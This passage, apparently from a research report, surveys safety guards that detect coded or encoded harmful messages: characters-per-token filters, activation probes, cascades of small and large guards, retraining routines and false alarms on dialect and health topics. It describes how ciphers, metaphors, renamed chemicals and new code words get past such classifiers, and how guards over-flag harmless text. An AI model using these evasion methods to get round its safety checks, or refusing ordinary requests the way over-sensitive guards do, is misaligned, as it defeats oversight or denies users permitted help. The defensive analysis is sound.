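The prompts also came from collections on subjects such as a computer game and science exhibits, so most were harmless, encoded or not. The test therefore measures how well the filter detects encoding, not harm. An operator who blocked everything it flagged would block harmless encoded text, such as a puzzle, as well as threats.

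By contrast, a euphemism in ordinary words stays above the threshold. If a 60-character sentence takes 13 tokens, it averages 4.6 characters per token. Swapping one common word for another of the same length leaves that average unchanged. Even a newly invented word that added two tokens would lower it only to 4.0, still well above the threshold.

Zychlinski and Kainan propose calculating the average over a few tokens at a time to catch a short disguised stretch in an otherwise ordinary message. A window that short would probably also flag some unusual surnames, product codes and foreign words.

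Ordinary Chinese and Arabic posed a larger problem because they already have few characters per token. The researchers therefore added an older, mostly English tokenizer that splits such text in a recognisable way, using six tokens for one three-character Chinese phrase. This keeps the filter from mistaking ordinary Chinese for a cipher. They did not try to detect disguised text in these scripts, so the method is untested on the split and look-alike characters in SinoGlyphBench.

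### Using what the generator understands

Another option is to use the comprehension of the generator itself, with a small classifier that detects harm from the generator's activations.

To build their detector, Jiao and colleagues first trained a linear probe at every layer of an unmodified model, with a penalty that pushed most of the probe's weights towards zero. They then kept the activations with the largest weights, gave more influence to layers whose probes worked well, and trained a small network on the combination. For a 4-billion-parameter model, this means training 14 million parameters, whereas developers usually fine-tune all 4 billion to make a guard.

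They estimate that a conventional guard needs about four times as much computation as their detector. That estimate assumes the guard writes four tokens, so the difference would be much smaller for a guard that answers with one. Their benchmarks contain plain harmful text, not ciphers or code words.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested a probe on harmful requests in five ciphers that the underlying Llama 3.1 model couldn't read. The probe scored about 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Even that small advantage may not reflect any decoding, since Zhang and colleagues found that request length alone could produce a score of 65%. After further training taught the model to decode the ciphers, the same probe scored 98.85% without being retrained.

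The probe could evidently recognise harm as soon as the model could read the message. A detector built on a generator can therefore recognise harm in coded messages, but only in those the generator can understand. This limitation may lessen with larger generators, because *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports that larger models lose less of their reasoning ability when they work in a cipher.

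Such a detector also adds very little computation once the generator is running. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter guard needs about 8 billion. The probe needs so few because it reuses activations the generator has already computed. A company that rents a model through an online service normally can't use such a probe because it doesn't have access to those activations.

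When a generator and its detector both fail to decode a message, the harm depends on who the message is for. A chatbot can't give a useful answer to a request it can't decode, so little harm follows. On a social platform, the post still reaches readers who may know the code. Shared errors of judgment are dangerous in both settings. If a euphemism leads the generator to treat a request as innocent, the generator may answer it, and a probe on the same activations may pass it for the same reason.

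A separate guard could catch some of these errors. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 attempts to obtain weapons-related information. A probe and a separate guard agreed less closely than two separate guards did, and combining the probe with the guard stopped more attacks than using either alone.

Simply mixing models from different developers is less dependable. Jiao and colleagues combined detectors built on Llama and Qwen models and raised their best average F1 from 86.7 to 87.7. However, pairs from different families averaged 86.1 and pairs from the same family averaged 86.4, even though they suggest that mixed pairs tend to do better.

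### Sending doubtful cases to a larger guard

Some operators, including OpenAI, use a cascade, in which a small guard decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a larger one. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) designed *GLiNER Guard*, with 147 million parameters, partly for this role. It takes 20 milliseconds per request, compared with 51 for the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard. But its F1 averages 73.8 across their safety tests, while YuFeng-XGuard's averages 86.4.

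If the cheap guard takes time *c*₁, the larger one takes *c*₂, and the cheap guard escalates a share *e* of the messages, the average time is

$$c = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

With these two guards, escalating 20% of messages would give an average latency of about 30 milliseconds per message. If more than about 61% were escalated, it would be faster to send every message straight to the larger guard.

The saving depends on the small guard having low confidence when it is wrong. This can fail with coded language, because a guard that takes a code word literally may be quite confident that the message is harmless.

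Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, but with unfamiliar attacks rather than code words. Their cascade starts with fixed patterns, then uses a classifier based on word frequency, and sends uncertain prompts to a 130-million-parameter language model. The cascade did well on prompts with surface disguises, with an F1 of 0.942, and sent only 3.8% of them to the language model.

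The F1 was 0.573 on attacks from sources that the word classifier had not been trained on. Majhi and colleagues explain that the classifier gives almost no weight to words missing from its training data. A new code word would cause the same problem. They report that the classifier confidently passed 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks (72%) and that the language model caught 397 of these. The other 1,910, or 60% of all the attacks, got through, nearly all because the language model never received them.

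Widening the range of scores that counted as uncertain sent more prompts to the language model and raised the F1 on unfamiliar attacks from 0.478 to 0.573. The cascade then cost an estimated $3.58 per million requests, compared with $6.80 for running the language model on every request.

The language model's F1 of 0.981 when used alone on the unfamiliar attacks is weak evidence for skipping the cascade, because 97% of the prompts in that test were attacks and flagging everything would have scored 0.985. The published figures imply that the model flagged roughly 40 of the 100 harmless prompts. Adding a stage can also introduce errors. On familiar attacks, putting fixed patterns at the front lowered the F1 from 0.968 to 0.909.

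Anthropic's system avoids part of the confidence problem by using a probe on the generator as its first stage. The probe scores the whole exchange as the generator writes, so a request that looked harmless can still trigger it once the generator starts to answer. If the score is high enough, a guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also classifies the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

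This guard receives the request together with the reply. Cunningham and colleagues had found that attackers could make a generator answer in metaphors or give dangerous chemicals innocent names. A guard that received only the reply could not identify the chemicals, but the request often explained the names. The table compares the successive systems. An attack counts as "serious" if it drew sufficiently detailed harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

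| System | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for requests and replies | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One guard for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

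The saving in computation is well established. The final system uses about a fortieth as much as the single guard for the whole exchange, because the probe escalates only about 5.5% of traffic. The improvement in security is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found about four serious attacks in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. The test questions and rewards also changed between systems.

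The systems cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where developers can describe in detail what they want to block. Coded abuse on a social platform is not limited to such a narrow subject. Even within biology, the complex cipher that Zhu and colleagues tested often got past an Anthropic classifier of this kind.

### New code words and the euphemism treadmill

If a term is too new for either guard to know, a larger guard helps only when the context reveals its meaning. Otherwise, someone has to discover the term and add it to the system.

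One way to find candidates is to look for words that are unusually common in a particular community. De Kock and colleagues ran this kind of statistical search on two extremist forums, but experts had to check the results and rejected almost seven Stormfront terms for each one they accepted. The search also misses words that are not yet common enough to stand out.

*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025), which Wang and colleagues cite among studies of coded expressions, treats finding emerging dog whistles as a separate task. It looks for them in the "common habitats" where they occur. This suits code words better than searching for odd spellings, because an ordinary word with a hidden meaning can be told from its innocent use mainly by where it appears and what surrounds it.

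A larger model can then help define the candidates. A developer can collect the example posts and forum description that helped Llama 3.3 so much, even though a guard checking a single post can't. A guard that takes a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, could receive the new definitions in its instructions, but most guards would need retraining.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a routine for retraining a guard as attacks change. Each round retrains the base model on new examples and examples kept from all earlier rounds, so that the guard doesn't forget old attacks. The new version goes into use only if its F1 reaches 95 and its results on earlier attacks have dropped by no more than 5 points. If the F1 is below 90, the system generates new training data. Starting from the base model each time lets developers discard a bad round completely. The routine isn't specific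 to code words, and it can train a guard only on attacks that somebody has noticed.

Once a guard knows a code word, users may replace it. Linguists have long observed a similar cycle in polite language, which the psychologist Steven Pinker named the euphemism treadmill. A euphemism takes on the unpleasant associations of what it refers to, until people want a new one. A filter can speed up the cycle on a platform by giving users another reason to abandon a word.

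This limits what faster updates can achieve. Suppose that developers need *L* days to find a new term and update the guard, and that users need another *R* days to notice and settle on a replacement. The share of time during which the guard doesn't know the current term is

$$\frac{L}{L+R}$$

If *L* is 30 days and *R* is 20, the guard is behind 60% of the time. Halving the developers' delay to 15 days reduces this only to 43%, because users then switch to new terms sooner. Making terms harder to replace would also help, but that depends mostly on the users.

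Real communities don't always follow the cycle. "Unalive" stayed in use after dictionaries had defined it, and far-right commenters kept using codes that they openly explained to others. Discovering a code remains useful when people keep using it, which they may do out of habit or because it marks them as members of a group.

Developers have to remove old code words as well as add new ones. If a group gives an ordinary word a hidden meaning and later stops using it that way, a guard that still treats the word as suspicious will flag only people who mean it literally.

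### Who bears the false alarms

Many harmless messages look like disguised ones. Dialects use spellings that are rare in a tokenizer's training data, bilingual writers mix scripts, and people make typing errors. HiveTraceGuard-Pro raised false alarms most often on text typed in the wrong keyboard layout, which happens when a Russian speaker forgets to switch layouts.

Wang and colleagues provide evidence that odd characters can cause false alarms even when they appear in words unrelated to the possible harm. Disguising only the words that a post's label depended on raised the false-alarm rate by 5.1 percentage points, and disguising only the rest of the post raised it by 4.8 points. The researchers warn moderators not to treat unusual writing, including dialect, mixed scripts and creative typography, as a sign of harm.

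Guards can raise false alarms on frank discussion of a sensitive subject even when the spelling is ordinary. Oblakov and colleagues found that their guard flagged 37% of harmless replies about cybercrime and 29% of those about weapons, compared with 4% of harmless replies in a broader Russian test. In a separate set of replies to attempted attacks, it flagged 40 of the 71 harmless ones, including more than half of those in which the chatbot had properly refused.

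Health questions probably pose the same difficulty, because people asking about contraception, drug use or suicidal thoughts need many of the words that appear in harmful messages. They may also write in code, as the TikTok creators did, because they expect a filter to block the plain words. If developers then train the guard to treat the code as a sign of harm, it may block these people whether they use code or plain words.

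Small differences in false-alarm rates add up for someone who writes often. HiveTraceGuard-Pro wrongly flags 5.3% of harmless requests on sensitive topics when they are in plain words and 13.9% when they are disguised. If errors were independent, a person who sent ten such requests would have a 42% chance of at least one false alarm in plain words and a 78% chance in text that looked disguised. In practice, the errors would probably fall on the same people repeatedly, because a person's dialect or subject changes little from one message to the next.

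An overall refusal rate can hide a higher rate of mistaken flags for a small group of users. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their separate guards to each refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the guards did. An operator who looked only at the overall rate would not have noticed this difference. Speakers of a dialect who make up a small share of a platform's users could also be flagged more often without the operator noticing.

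Sending odd-looking text to a larger guard would be fairer than blocking it. In Anthropic's system, more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe escalates are allowed through. The characters-per-token filter could also select messages for a closer check, which would usually delay a harmless message by a fraction of a second instead of blocking it. This still relies on the larger model to understand unusual writing, and in SinoGlyphBench false alarms rose for models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.
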